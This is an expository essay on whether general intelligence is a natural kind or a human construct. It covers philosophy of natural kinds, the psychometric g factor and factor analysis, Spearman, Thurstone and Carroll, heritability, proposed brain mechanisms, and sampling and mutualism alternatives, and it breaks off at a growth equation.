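# Is general intelligence a natural kind or a human construct?

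## What the question asks

In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, have since asked whether even humans are truly general, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026).

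Psychologists have used the term "general intelligence" since 1904, long before the argument about machines, for whatever makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In everyday speech, an intelligent person learns quickly, reasons soundly and copes with unfamiliar problems. Engineers and investors now speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with a wide range of abilities, and they usually judge that range by comparison with humans. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, remarks that the AI debate has gone on largely without reference to the psychologists' work. In AI, "general" usually refers to how many things a system can do or learn, whereas in psychology it refers to a correlation between abilities, which a group of people could show at any level of skill.

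A philosophical disagreement underlies both uses. Some people think of intelligence as they think of temperature, which bodies had before anyone built a thermometer. Others regard it as a construct, a concept that scientists introduce to organise their observations. These positions are less opposed than they sound, because a construct may name something that exists apart from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) includes the philosopher Ian Hacking's examples of two constructed categories, only one of which had members. The category of child abuse goes back to discussions among paediatricians in Denver in 1961, and investigators found real children whom it described. The other category was satanic ritual abuse. A long inquiry in Britain in the 1990s investigated reports of it and substantiated none of them.

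### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether intelligence is real may be asking how it relates to tests, how it relates to human interests, or whether it is a single thing.

A critic might ask how a psychologist knows that an IQ test measures intelligence. The psychologist could reply that intelligence is simply whatever the test measures. The test then cannot be wrong, but, as Khalidi (2024) explains in *Natural Kinds*, critics can object that this reply is circular and leaves the concept empty. To avoid the circularity, the psychologist needs to identify properties that accompany intelligence and that the test does not itself measure. If a test can be wrong about intelligence, then intelligence exists independently of tests.

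A category can meet that condition and still have boundaries that depend on people. No test defines the culinary vegetables, and a cook can be wrong about whether an unfamiliar root is one, but the category exists because people cook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places it, along with cars manufactured in Germany, among classifications that are neither arbitrary nor natural, because they reflect human interests. Intelligence might be similar. Reasoning, learning and calculating would all be real, but people would have grouped them under one word, and left out balance and singing, because of what they happen to value.

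Whether a category forms a single kind is a separate question from whether its members exist independently of us. Jewellers sell two distinct minerals as jade. Both exist whether or not anyone tests for them or wants them, but jade is not one thing. Khalidi reports a similar suggestion that perhaps memory as such is not a natural grouping, but episodic memory (of events one has lived through) and semantic memory (of facts) are.

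People arguing about intelligence often establish an answer to one of these questions and then claim to have answered another. If IQ scores predict job performance, that is evidence that the tests measure something that exists outside the tests, but it could be several unrelated abilities added together. Conversely, a historian might show that a society values a particular set of skills for its own reasons, but those skills might still have a common cause. The word "general" concerns the question of unity, so a person can believe in a dozen real mental abilities and deny that there is a general one.

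### What makes a grouping natural

Philosophers call a grouping a natural kind when it reflects how the world is organised, so that learning about some members supports predictions about others. The members need not occur in nature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* points out that elements made in a laboratory are candidates too. So knowing that engineers built a machine does not settle whether it belongs to the same kind as a thinking animal.

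The strictest account of natural kinds requires an essence, which is a property that every member of the kind has and nothing else has. Gold is the standard example. Its essence is atomic number 79, meaning 79 protons in the nucleus. A metal that resembles gold but has a different number of protons is not gold. Kinds of this sort have sharp boundaries; chlorine has 17 protons and argon has 18, and no atom has a number in between. If intelligence were a kind in this sense, all intelligent beings would share a single property that everything else lacks.

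Biological species fit this pattern badly, because their members vary and almost any typical feature may be missing in some healthy individual. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that a species is a homeostatic property cluster, a set of properties that tend to occur together because some causal mechanism keeps them together. "Homeostatic" means that departures from the cluster tend not to last. For example, if a species relies on camouflage, an animal born with a conspicuous coat is more likely to be eaten before it breeds, so the odd colour seldom spreads. Interbreeding and shared patterns of growth also keep members alike. A naturalist who has examined a few members can therefore usually predict the colour, size and habits of the next one. The cluster has vague borders, and no single property in it has to be essential.

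According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Carl Craver objects to Boyd's account because people must decide, partly by convention, when two mechanisms are of the same kind and where one ends and another begins. This objection matters for minds because such decisions are harder in a brain, where processes overlap, than in a population of moths.

A looser account does not require the mechanism and counts as a kind any grouping that supports successful induction, that is, reasoning from cases already examined to new ones. Khalidi gives the example of things that are round and green, which include Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. Knowing that an object belongs to this group tells you nothing further about it. He contrasts this with unmarried men, who form a group only because societies have a convention of marriage. In many societies, though,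 they differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment, so membership carries information that the definition does not contain. Matthew Slater defends a version of this account on which the properties need only stay together reliably enough for prediction and explanation, whatever the reason they do. Khalidi (2023), in *Cognitive Kinds*, also requires the properties to be causally connected, but does not require a special mechanism to hold them in balance.

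Marc Ereshefsky and Thomas Reydon have challenged the tie between natural kinds and induction. They observe that many biologists classify organisms by descent, which can separate two populations that still resemble each other in nearly every respect, or unite ancestors and descendants that differ greatly. Chakravartty (2022), in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, replies that "descended from this ancestor" is a property from which biologists infer a great deal about evolutionary history. The reply seems right, but it stretches "induction" to cover explanations of the past as well as predictions about new cases, which makes it easier for a grouping to qualify as a natural kind.

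Another problem with the loosest account is that it will count "intelligent" as a kind if the category turns out to be a good predictor, without settling whether the category depends on human interests. Chakravartty notes that realists and conventionalists both treat inductive success as the mark of a kind. Realists explain the success by saying that the category follows a division in the world. Conventionalists, who hold that kinds exist only through people's ways of classifying, say that the category is useful for our purposes.

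Part of that question may rest on an ambiguity, since human interests can either pick out a division that already exists or create one. John Dupré holds that the world supports countless overlapping classifications, all of them objective, and that people choose among them according to what they want to know. *Cognitive Kinds* similarly argues that human interests determine which causal structures researchers attend to but don't change those structures. On this view, the fact that people named intelligence only because they care about it does little to show that it is a human construct. A critic also has to show that the performances would have nothing in common without that interest.

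### Things that depend on minds

Many philosophers require natural kinds to be mind-independent. On Chakravartty's definition, something is mind-independent if its existence does not depend on anyone's thinking that it exists. Intelligence could not exist without minds, but that alone does not rule it out under this definition. All mental properties need minds in order to exist, and most of them still do not depend on what people think about them.

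A mind-independent fact is one that holds whatever anyone believes, values or measures, and a fact about somebody's mind can be of this sort. Memory, for example, would not exist without minds, but people remember and forget whether or not they have a theory of memory, and a false theory does not change what they can recall. Researchers can therefore be wrong about memory, for instance about whether it is one capacity or two, and can discover the facts much as chemists discover facts about gold. Facts about money are not mind-independent in this sense, because banknotes are money only as long as people treat them as money.

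Intelligence might resemble memory or money. If it resembles memory, a person or an animal has it whatever observers think. But some philosophers hold that certain mental facts depend partly on how other people interpret a thinker. In *Cognitive Kinds*, Khalidi calls such facts response-dependent and gives the example of whether someone possesses a given concept. If intelligence were response-dependent, it would be closer to money.

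Philosophers disagree about how much would then be lost. Khalidi argues that mind-independence is the wrong test and that a kind is real if it is part of the causal structure of the world. He counts money and gender as real kinds because they have robust effects, even though they depend on how people respond to one another. In *Natural Kinds, Mind Independence, and Defeasibility* (2018), Ereshefsky proposes instead that a classification must be defeasible, meaning open to being shown wrong. These proposals make "real" a broader word than "mind-independent". Someone who adopts them can say that intelligence is fully real and also depends partly on how people see it, which will sound like a contradiction to a reader who treats the two words as equivalent. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether a disputant is discussing if intelligence is real or if it is mind-independent.

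### The positive manifold

The main evidence that general intelligence exists is a pattern in test scores. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's examination results with estimates of their intelligence and found that all the measures correlated positively. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 when the score on one test doesn't help you guess the score on another (at least by a straight-line rule), and 1 when it allows a perfect guess. Across a population, scores on different mental tests all correlate positively with one another, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. For example, people who know more words than average also tend to be somewhat better than average at completing a series of shapes.

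Krakauer recounts that researchers have replicated the pattern with many sets of tests and in many populations. The correlations are positive but can be weak. *A General Dimension of Genetic Sharing Across Diverse Cognitive Traits* reports correlations from 0.074 to 0.490, with an average of 0.232, among seven tests taken by adults. At the bottom of that range, one score is almost useless for predicting the other.

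Spearman suggested that each score has two sources: a general one, *g*, that all the tests share, and one specific to the test, *s*. Factor analysis is the family of statistical methods that grew from this idea. Researchers use it to look for a small number of underlying dimensions that would account for a table of correlations. Principal component analysis, the simplest relative of these methods, needs only arithmetic in an easy case.

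In a simple example, four tests all correlate with one another at 0.5. Their scores are on a common scale, so that each test has a variance (a measure of how widely people's scores spread) of 1 and the total variance is 4. The method finds the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person, under the rule that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Without this rule, choosing larger weights would increase the variance. Because the tests have equal variances and correlations, the best weights are equal, at ½ each.

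The variance of this sum has two parts. The tests' own variances contribute 4 × ¼ × 1 = 1. The correlations contribute the rest: each test has three partners, which makes twelve pairings, and 12 × ¼ × 0.5 = 1.5. The result is 2.5, or, in the shorter form that textbooks prefer,

1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5.

This number is the component's eigenvalue. Dividing it by the total of 4 shows that the component accounts for 62.5% of the variance. The remaining 1.5 is split equally among three other components, each with an eigenvalue of 0.5, or 12.5% of the variance. These describe contrasts between tests, such as being better at the first than at the second. If the tests were unrelated, all four components would have an eigenvalue of 1, so none would stand out.

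According to Krakauer, the first component usually explains 40 to 60% of the variance in human test batteries. In the seven-test study, it explained a little less, 35.8%. The formula gives nearly the same figure from the average correlation alone: 1 + 6 × 0.232 is about 2.39, and 2.39 out of 7 is 34%. The actual figure is slightly higher because the correlations are unequal and the method gives more weight to the tests that correlate most with the rest.

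Such percentages are easy to misread because they depend on the number of tests as well as on how closely the tests agree. If every correlation is 0.5, the first component accounts for 75% of the variance with two tests, 62.5% with four and 55% with ten, although nothing about the people has changed. The percentages also depend on the method. Principal component analysis divides up all the variance, including random error and whatever is peculiar to one test, and Floyd and colleagues (2009) cite several demonstrations that it tends to inflate the estimates. Factor analysis is designed to exclude variance that the tests don't share. In the four-test example, a general factor that accounts for half the variance of each test is enough to produce the correlations of 0.5, so factor analysis gives 50% where principal component analysis gives 62.5%.

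### The statistic and the ability

The arithmetic behind the 62.5% does not establish that it measures something in people's heads. Whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, the first component gives every test a positive weight, whatever the numbers describe. This follows from the Perron–Frobenius theorem in matrix algebra. The height, arm length, hand span and foot length of a thousand adults would also yield a general factor, in this case of bodily size, but biologists would need other evidence to determine whether one cause makes people large all over. A general factor in test scores likewise restates the positive manifold in one number per test and adds no independent evidence about the cause.

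*What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?* (Serpico, 2018) distinguishes two things that psychologists call *g*. One is the g factor, the statistic that summarises the correlations among test scores. The other is a general ability, a single cause inside each person that is supposed to produce those correlations. Krakauer makes the same distinction, calling them "psychometric *g*" and "psychological *g*".

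The g factor summarises correlations across a population and describes how its members differ, so it cannot be found by testing one person alone. Researchers can work out a person's score on the factor, but only by comparison with many other people's results. An underlying general ability, by contrast, would be in the person whether or not anyone else had taken the tests. Spearman thought of it as a form of mental energy. Later researchers have sought it in working memory, processing speed, neural efficiency and brain size.

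Hardly anyone disputes the g factor as a summary of correlations, which Serpico calls "fairly uncontroversial". The best-known dissenter was the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who concluded that the general factor is a statistical artefact with nothing real behind it. One of his chief targets was principal component analysis. His criticism of the method had some merit, since Floyd and colleagues note that it can produce a first component with all positive weights even when some of the correlations are too weak to distinguish from zero. This is a reason to distrust a particular percentage of variance attributed to that component, but the positive correlations are still visible in the table before any factor analysis.

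Researchers have disputed for a century whether a general ability underlies the g factor. Serpico quotes the psychologist Lazar Stankov, who holds that no single cognitive process explains the g factor and that many processes, some of them not cognitive, contribute to it. Other researchers accept the statistic but treat it as an index, a number that sums up a system without causing anything in it. Their opponents think the positive manifold is too regular to have no common source. Critics say that inferring the ability from the statistic without further evidence is reification, which means treating a summary as if it were a thing. Even if that inference is unsupported, the ability may exist, just as a biologist might discover a growth hormone behind the factor of bodily size. Whether the g factor itself would then be a natural kind is a further question.

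## The view that tests reveal a real general ability

Psychologists who believe in an underlying general ability argue that the simplest explanation of the positive manifold is that all the tests draw on a single ability, and that some people have more of it. If they are right, psychologists should find the same factor in very different sets of tests, high scorers should also do better at school and at work, and researchers should eventually find the ability's basis in genes and brains. Charles Spearman began this argument. Its best-known later defenders were Arthur Jensen, John Carroll and Linda Gottfredson, although Carroll was more cautious than Jensen about what causes the pattern.

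### Spearman's inference

In *General Intelligence* (1904), Spearman tested how finely the twenty-four oldest children of a Berkshire village school could distinguish musical pitches, shades of grey and weights. He compared the results with rankings of the children's cleverness in school and common sense outside it. The sensory tests correlated with the rankings at only 0.38 on average.

Spearman thought that the true relationship was much closer and that poor measurement was hiding it. The rankings of intelligence correlated with one another at just 0.55, and the sensory tests at 0.25. If the rankings and the sensory tests had exactly the same thing in common, measures this rough would be expected to correlate at about

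√(0.55 × 0.25) = 0.37,

and he had found 0.38. He concluded that whatever the rankings of intelligence shared was identical to whatever the sensory tests shared.

With so few children, the correction is fragile. If the sensory tests had correlated with one another at 0.35, the same formula would have given an estimated true correlation of about 0.87, which is compatible with two related but distinct abilities.

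Spearman's better evidence came from a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow, where he had examination results in four subjects, a pitch test and a ranking for music. A single common cause would produce a more specific pattern than a table of positive correlations. Each test would have a loading, a number for how strongly it depends on the cause, and the correlation between two tests would be the product of their loadings. With four tests, there are three ways to divide them into two pairs. Multiplying the two correlations should give the same answer each way, because the result is always the product of all four loadings. Spearman's figures for classics, French, mathematics and music come close:

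- classics with French, mathematics with music: 0.83 × 0.51 = 0.42
- classics with mathematics, French with music: 0.70 × 0.57 = 0.40
- classics with music, French with mathematics: 0.63 × 0.67 = 0.42

Spearman noticed this regularity as a constant ranking of the subjects. Whichever subject he compared the others with, classics correlated with it most and music usually least. The pattern weakened for closely related subjects. Two Latin papers, for example, had something in common that they didn't share with two French papers.

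Spearman inferred that dissimilar mental activities correlate only because they all depend on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He thus allowed for a group of functions, which would not be a single ability, and psychologists still dispute whether there is one or several. He did not discuss the nature of the function in the paper, and he wrote that the law needed far more evidence before anyone could accept it.

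### Rotating the factors

In 1938 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone analysed test scores by a different method and found seven "primary" abilities but no general factor. Jensen (1984) lists the abilities as reasoning, verbal comprehension, verbal fluency, number, spatial visualisation, perceptual speed and associative memory. Stephen Jay Gould emphasised this result in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He argued that nobody is justified in treating *g* as a real thing in the head if it appears in one analysis and vanishes in another that fits the data equally well.

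A small example shows how a general factor can disappear. Suppose there are six tests, two verbal, two spatial and two numerical. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.6, and tests of different kinds at 0.3. An analyst can picture each test as an arrow, with closely correlated tests pointing in similar directions. The six arrows then form a loose bundle containing three tighter pairs. A factor is an axis that the analyst places among the arrows. The analyst can run the first axis through the middle of the bundle, fairly close to every test, and use further axes for the remaining differences. The analyst can also rotate the axes until each passes close to one pair. The axes then represent verbal, spatial and numerical ability, and none of them is general. Rotating the axes does not move the arrows, so the new axes reproduce the correlations exactly as well as the old ones.

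The pairs still lean towards one another, however. If the analyst lets each axis run straight through its pair, the axes no longer stand at right angles, which means that the three abilities correlate. Spearman's correction gives the size of the correlation:

0.3 / √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.5.

The analyst can then factor the correlations among the abilities, and a general factor reappears one level up. In this example it accounts for half the variance of each ability. Each ability accounts for 60% of the variance of each of its tests, so the general factor accounts for 30% of the variance of every test.

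Thurstone came to accept this result. In *Factorial Studies of Intelligence* (1941), he and Thelma Gwinn Thurstone analysed sixty tests and included a section on a possible second-order general factor. *Factorial analysis of Thurstone's seven primary abilities* (1943) reported a general factor in the scores of 170 engineering students. Carroll writes in *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)* (1995) that Thurstone had suspected early on that his primary abilities might correlate. He published an uncorrelated solution in 1938 partly because a colleague warned him that too many innovations in one study would weaken its impact.

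Gould knew about the second-order factor but dismissed it as weak, and as only a restatement of the fact that nearly all the correlations are positive. He seems to have been wrong about its strength. Carroll estimates that a higher-order factor such as *g* typically makes up about half of the variance that a test shares with other tests, as it does in the example above. Carroll also points out that the geometry doesn't require the primary abilities to correlate positively, so the fact that they do is a finding about people.

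Gould's other objection still holds, because a second-order factor is still a summary of correlations. Rotation therefore doesn't count against the general factor, but the factor's reappearance after rotation gives no reason to believe in a single cause. Carroll largely agrees, writing that the causal reading of any factor "is only a hypothesis" and reporting that psychologists were still debating whether *g* is one indivisible trait or a composite of several.

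### The same factor from different tests

For *Human cognitive abilities* (1993), the largest survey in the field, Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets from seventy years of research and arranged the results in three levels. *Giftedness*, a 2026 review, describes these as more than 70 narrow abilities at the bottom, eight broad ones such as memory and processing speed in the middle, and *g* at the top. John Horn and Raymond Cattell also arranged abilities in a hierarchy, but they rejected a single factor above the broad abilities.

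Later analyses have mostly favoured Carroll on this point. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) presents Carroll's previously unpublished analysis of 46 tests, along with a new analysis that supported his model over two prominent rivals. *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies* goes further and concludes that Carroll had probably extracted too many broad abilities in most of the data sets it re-examined. Almost none of these abilities added much information beyond the general factor.

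A survey of this kind can show that a general factor appears repeatedly without showing that it is the same factor each time. Carroll warned that a set of highly verbal tests will yield a *g* biased towards verbal ability. If the factor changed with every set of tests, it would look like a product of the psychologist's choices.

*Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) describes a study designed to check this view. It notes that some earlier evidence was weaker than it looked. When researchers extracted *g* from one set of tests by several methods, the resulting scores correlated at 0.93 or more, but a theorem from 1938 predicts such agreement. If many tests all correlate positively, any two totals that give every test a positive weight will rank people in nearly the same order. Comparing *g* across different sets of tests is more informative.

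Johnson and colleagues had such data from 436 adults in the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart. The participants, mostly separated twins and their spouses, came from several countries and were aged 18 to 79. They took three test batteries, which different psychologists had built on different ideas of what intelligence includes. One emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, another emphasised non-verbal reasoning and visualising patterns, and the third was the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test. Together they supplied 42 test scores, and no task appeared in more than one battery. The researchers extracted a general factor from each battery, and the estimated correlations among the three factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. A model with one general factor for all three batteries fitted the data about as well as a model with three.

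The figures describe factors from which the statistical model has removed measurement error and anything specific to a single test, so the participants' raw total scores would agree less closely. Even so, the result is hard to explain if *g* depends on the details of particular tests.

*Still just 1 g* (2008) describes a replication with a very different sample, 500 Dutch seamen of similar age and a somewhat narrow range of ability. They took five batteries that included many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. The correlations among the batteries' general factors were at least 0.95, except those involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which were as low as 0.77. That test consists of only four tasks, all pattern-completion puzzles, so its general factor probably partly reflects skill at that kind of puzzle. Psychologists seem to be able to recover the common factor from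 different batteries, as long as each battery is varied.

*Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* refers to many data sets from around the world and reports that researchers could extract a general factor from almost all of them, although the correlations between subtests varied considerably.

All these batteries come from psychologists who roughly agreed on which performances count as mental. Johnson and colleagues left out a test of aesthetic judgement because they did not consider it directly relevant to cognitive ability, and skipped tests of originality, drawing and auditory ability to save time. Their result shows that *g* is stable across the kinds of abilities intelligence testers choose to measure, but leaves open who should decide which abilities count. It also doesn't show that *g* has a single cause, because any two large and varied batteries would share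 nearly the same general factor even if each test drew on a broad sample of many separate abilities.

### Prediction outside the tests

Defenders of the g factor argue that it measures more than a talent for taking tests, because it predicts much that happens elsewhere. According to Curry (2021), in *g as bridge model*, conscientiousness is the only other psychological measure that competes with *g* as a predictor of how far people go in education, how complex their jobs are and what social position they reach. Gottfredson's 1997 article *Why g matters: The complexity of everyday life* explains this by the complicated problems that people keep meeting at work and in daily life. A general ability to deal with complexity would help with all of them.

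The general factor in cognitive tests is most strongly related to academic achievement. Kaufman and colleagues (2012) compared it with the general factor in tests of reading, mathematics and writing, using two nationally representative samples of 2,520 and 4,969 children and adolescents. The two factors correlated at 0.83 on average, so they were closely related but not identical.

School achievement is not a fully independent check, though. Spearman derived his general factor largely from school examinations, and many intelligence tests still include vocabulary and arithmetic, which schools teach. Success at work overlaps less with what the tests measure, but employers often select by qualifications, so test scores may predict it partly because they predict how well people do at school.

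Curry also cites an older argument by the philosophers Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin that test scores may partly reflect ambition, patience or familiarity with tests. These traits would help people in classrooms and offices too. The predictions are therefore good evidence that IQ tests measure something beyond themselves, but they do little to show whether it is a single ability or a sum of several traits.

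### Heritability and genes

Behavioural geneticists offer another reason to think that the scores reflect something in people. They estimate the heritability of IQ, which is the share of the variance in a population, in a given environment, that genetic differences account for:

heritability = genetic variance / total variance.

Serpico gives the usual range for the heritability of IQ as 50 to 80%. Many of the estimates come from twins. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If the IQs of identical twins correlate at 0.8 and those of fraternal twins at 0.5, and both kinds of twin have equally similar upbringings, the extra half of shared genes accounts for the difference of 0.3. All the genes together would account for twice as much, so the heritability would be 60%.

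This percentage describes differences within a population, and it changes when circumstances change. IQ scales usually have a variance of 225. With a heritability of 60%, genetic differences account for 135 of that and everything else for 90. If more equal schools and homes cut the 90 to 45, heritability would rise to 135 out of 180, or 75%, although nobody's genes had changed.

Block objects to a common misreading of such numbers. A heritability of 80% does not mean that genes produced 80% of any one person's intelligence, and it does not reveal how genes affect anyone. His examples are fingers and earrings. Genes cause people to grow five fingers on each hand, but most of the variation in the number of fingers comes from accidents, so its heritability is low. When only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable because it matched a difference in chromosomes almost perfectly,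 though the cause was a social convention. Genes could similarly affect IQ in ways that have little to do with the brain's power to reason, for instance by influencing how teachers treat a child.

Realists can argue that the heritability of IQ counts against treating it as an arbitrary number. But heritability does little to show whether intelligence is a single ability. Geneticists generally assume that many genes each add a little to a person's IQ, as they do to height. If a dozen separate mental abilities were each heritable, a score that combined them would also be heritable.

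Studies of whether the same genetic variants influence different abilities provide more direct evidence on whether general ability is a single thing. *A General Dimension of Genetic Sharing Across Diverse Cognitive Traits* examined how far the variants associated with each of the seven tests mentioned earlier were also associated with the others. A general genetic factor accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic variance in the tests, but the share ranged from 9% for one test to 95% for another. This is some of the best evidence that the positive manifold has a biological basis. The 58% average is compatible with shared variants affecting one general ability on which every test depends, affecting several brain systems separately, or improving one ability that then helps the others to develop.

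### The search for a mechanism

To settle the matter, realists would need to find the ability itself. Jensen turned Spearman's idea of mental energy into a claim about speed, because people with higher *g* tend to react faster in simple laboratory tasks. By 2011 he identified intelligence with the frequency at which electrical activity in the nervous system rises and falls. Curry replies that brain imaging has not supported this, since faster brainwaves are not straightforwardly associated with greater processing power. That counts against Jensen's theory of what makes people quick, but the correlation between reaction time and test scores still needs an explanation.

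Rex Jung and Richard Haier's parieto-frontal integration theory locates intelligence in a network linking the parietal lobes, towards the back of the brain, with the frontal lobes. In their theory, intelligence depends on how efficiently this network supports perception, memory, judgement and action. Curry accepts that the network is at work when people take IQ tests but objects that locating it does not identify a mechanism. Its efficiency could have many sources, and Jung and Haier do not say which one accounts for the differences between people. When critics pressed them in 2007, they claimed only that it was too early to rule out a neural basis for a general factor.

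Curry considers working memory the most promising candidate. It is the capacity to hold information in mind and use it, as when someone repeats a phone number while looking for a pen. Working memory capacity has a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with fluid *g*, the factor behind tests of reasoning that require little prior knowledge. Some researchers have found that increasing working memory capacity increases fluid *g*.

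Working memory correlates less strongly with *g* as a whole, at between 0.3 and 0.6, than with fluid *g*. Its correlation with crystallised *g*, the factor behind tests that draw on what people know, is also lower. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, so working memory and *g* share between 9 and 36% of their variance. Working memory is also more closely related to verbal tests than to spatial ones, which is hard to explain if it is a general cause. Processing speed and the ability to learn associations seem to contribute separately to reasoning scores. Some of the researchers who discovered the link between working memory and fluid *g* now think that a third factor explains both.

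A defender of the reduction could reply that fluid *g* is the core of intelligence and that knowledge is a side effect. In support of this reply, Curry notes that reasoning tests such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people complete patterns of shapes, tend to have the highest loadings on *g*. Johnson and colleagues' figures don't fit that claim. Raven's loading was 0.67, while the three vocabulary tests had loadings of 0.81 or 0.82, and a test of working out relationships in a family tree had the highest, at 0.85. The participants took a slightly modified version of Raven's test, so the comparison isn't decisive, but it gives little support for dismissing knowledge as a side effect.

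Curry's deeper objection would apply even if the correlation were perfect. Psychologists can measure one person's working memory without comparing that person to anyone else, which they cannot do with *g*. He argues that treating working memory and *g* as the same thing would confuse a mechanism inside each person with a comparison between people, and would add nothing to what psychologists already know about working memory.

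The first part of this objection seems too strong. "Taller than average" is also a comparison, but it depends on each person's height, so a comparative score can reflect a quantity in the individual. But the comparison alone cannot show that it is the same kind of quantity in everyone. Two people might get the same score on *g*, one because of an excellent working memory and the other because of wide knowledge and quick associative learning. Realists would have to rule this out, and none of the mechanisms proposed so far allows them to.

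## The view that the g factor is a by-product of many abilities

The positive correlations among tests, from which realists infer a single general ability, could have other causes. Psychologists have worked out three in mathematical detail. Tests might draw on overlapping parts of a large pool of small mental elements, separate abilities might help one another grow, or different tests might depend on some of the same processes for controlling attention. In each case, a g factor appears in the scores although no single ability produces it.

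### Thomson's pool of elements

Spearman argued that only a general factor could produce tables of correlations as orderly as his. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced such a table with dice. Throw some dice and add them up, leave half of them on the table, and throw the rest again. Over many such pairs of throws, the two totals correlate at 0.5, because half of the dice are common to both. More generally, the correlation between two totals is

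number of shared dice / √(dice in the first total × dice in the second).

Thomson then designed ten imaginary tests, each scored as the total of certain dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test and the other 36 counted towards between two and five, so no die counted towards all ten. Even so, the correlations differed by only 0.016 on average from those in a table that did contain a general factor, and he estimated that an experimenter would need to test more than a thousand people to tell the two tables apart. He and his students also threw the dice 5,220 times to imitate a class of 36 boys, and the results passed Spearman's own test for a general factor.

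Thomson chose those overlaps deliberately, but random ones work too. In his later versions, which Tredoux (2025) reviews in *A Gaggle of g's*, each test samples from a large pool of independent elements that Thomson called bonds. Suppose the pool has 1,000 equally variable elements, each test uses a random 500 of them, and a person's score is the sum of the elements used. An element in one test has an even chance of being in another, so any two tests share about 250. The expected correlation is

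250 / √(500 × 500) = 0.5.

Four such tests give the same table as the earlier example, in which four tests all correlated at 0.5, so they also give the same general factor. The table is the same whether the scores came from one ability or from a thousand elements.

The general factor comes from the overlaps between pairs of tests, and different pairs can share different elements. The elements common to all four tests are too few to serve as a small general ability that explains the correlations. About one element in sixteen belongs to all four, and if the tests shared nothing else, they would correlate at only 0.125. With ten tests, about one element in a thousand belongs to all of them, but the correlations are still 0.5.

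Tests can also use different shares of the pool. If one test uses a share *p* and another a share *q*, their expected correlation is √(*pq*), so shares of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.4. Each test has a loading equal to the square root of its share, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Spearman had taken this pattern as the sign of a common cause.

Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction, because he had shown only that the mathematics left the question open. Tredoux objects that Thomson's later theory doesn't remove general ability. If every element can contribute to every test, then each element is a piece of general ability, and Thomson has only cut *g* into small parts. The objection is partly right, because a person whose elements are stronger in total will tend to do better on any test, and that total is as real as the weight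 of a heap of stones. But the total has no effect beyond the effects of its parts, and two people can have the same total without being strong in any of the same elements. Whether to call this total "general ability" is largely a choice of words, but Thomson's theory does imply, as a matter of fact, that neuroscientists should not expect to find one mechanism behind it.

### Shalizi's simulation

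The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, revived Thomson's argument with a computer simulation. He created 500 abilities that tests could share and another 2,266 that each belonged to a single test, all independent of one another. Each of eleven tests summed between 232 and 882 of these abilities, and only three abilities appeared in every test. He then generated scores for 1,000 imaginary people. A single factor accounted for 47.8% of the variance, and a standard statistical check gave no reason to add a second. This first run was unusually favourable to his argument. When he repeated the simulation 1,000 times, assigning new abilities to the tests each time, a single factor accounted for 29% of the variance on average.

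The blogger Dalliard replied in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* that Shalizi had made three clear errors and left out the best evidence for *g*. A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *g, a statistical myth*, calls this reply uncharitable, because Shalizi had written that he did not mean thousands of independent abilities as a serious account of thinking. But the post adds that his case would be stronger if he had offered a believable account of thinking that fits the data and contains nothing like *g*.

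The simulation does not fit the data very well. Shalizi concedes that a single factor accounts for his simulated scores too well, since real batteries such as the Wechsler scale fail the single-factor check that his imaginary tests passed. His title also overstates his argument. He accepts that a single cause of mental performance might exist, and argues only that factor analysis provides no evidence of one. The simulation does support that narrower claim.

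*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) summarises other objections to sampling theory as an account of real minds, made by Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck. If tests correlate because they share elements, complex tests should have the highest loadings, yet some very narrow tests have high loadings too. Repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating it backwards seem to need much the same elements, but they correlate only modestly. Scanning a display and scanning one's memory seem unrelated but correlate strongly. A defender can answer that the tests overlap in ways that are not apparent, but nobody can check this because there is no independent way to count the elements a test uses. Jensen considered the theory too vague to refute directly.

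### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues compare the mind to a lake. Biologists might find that lakes with clear water also tend to have more plants and more kinds of fish. Each of these conditions can promote the others, so biologists would not need a single "lake factor" to explain why they occur together. In the same way, a child with a better short-term memory can develop better strategies for solving problems, and these strategies make short-term memory more efficient. Curry gives the example of language and reasoning: people who can think something through can put it into words better, which helps them think it through.

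The theory is called mutualism, after relationships in which species benefit each other, and its growth equation comes from population biology:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + (aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ) Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

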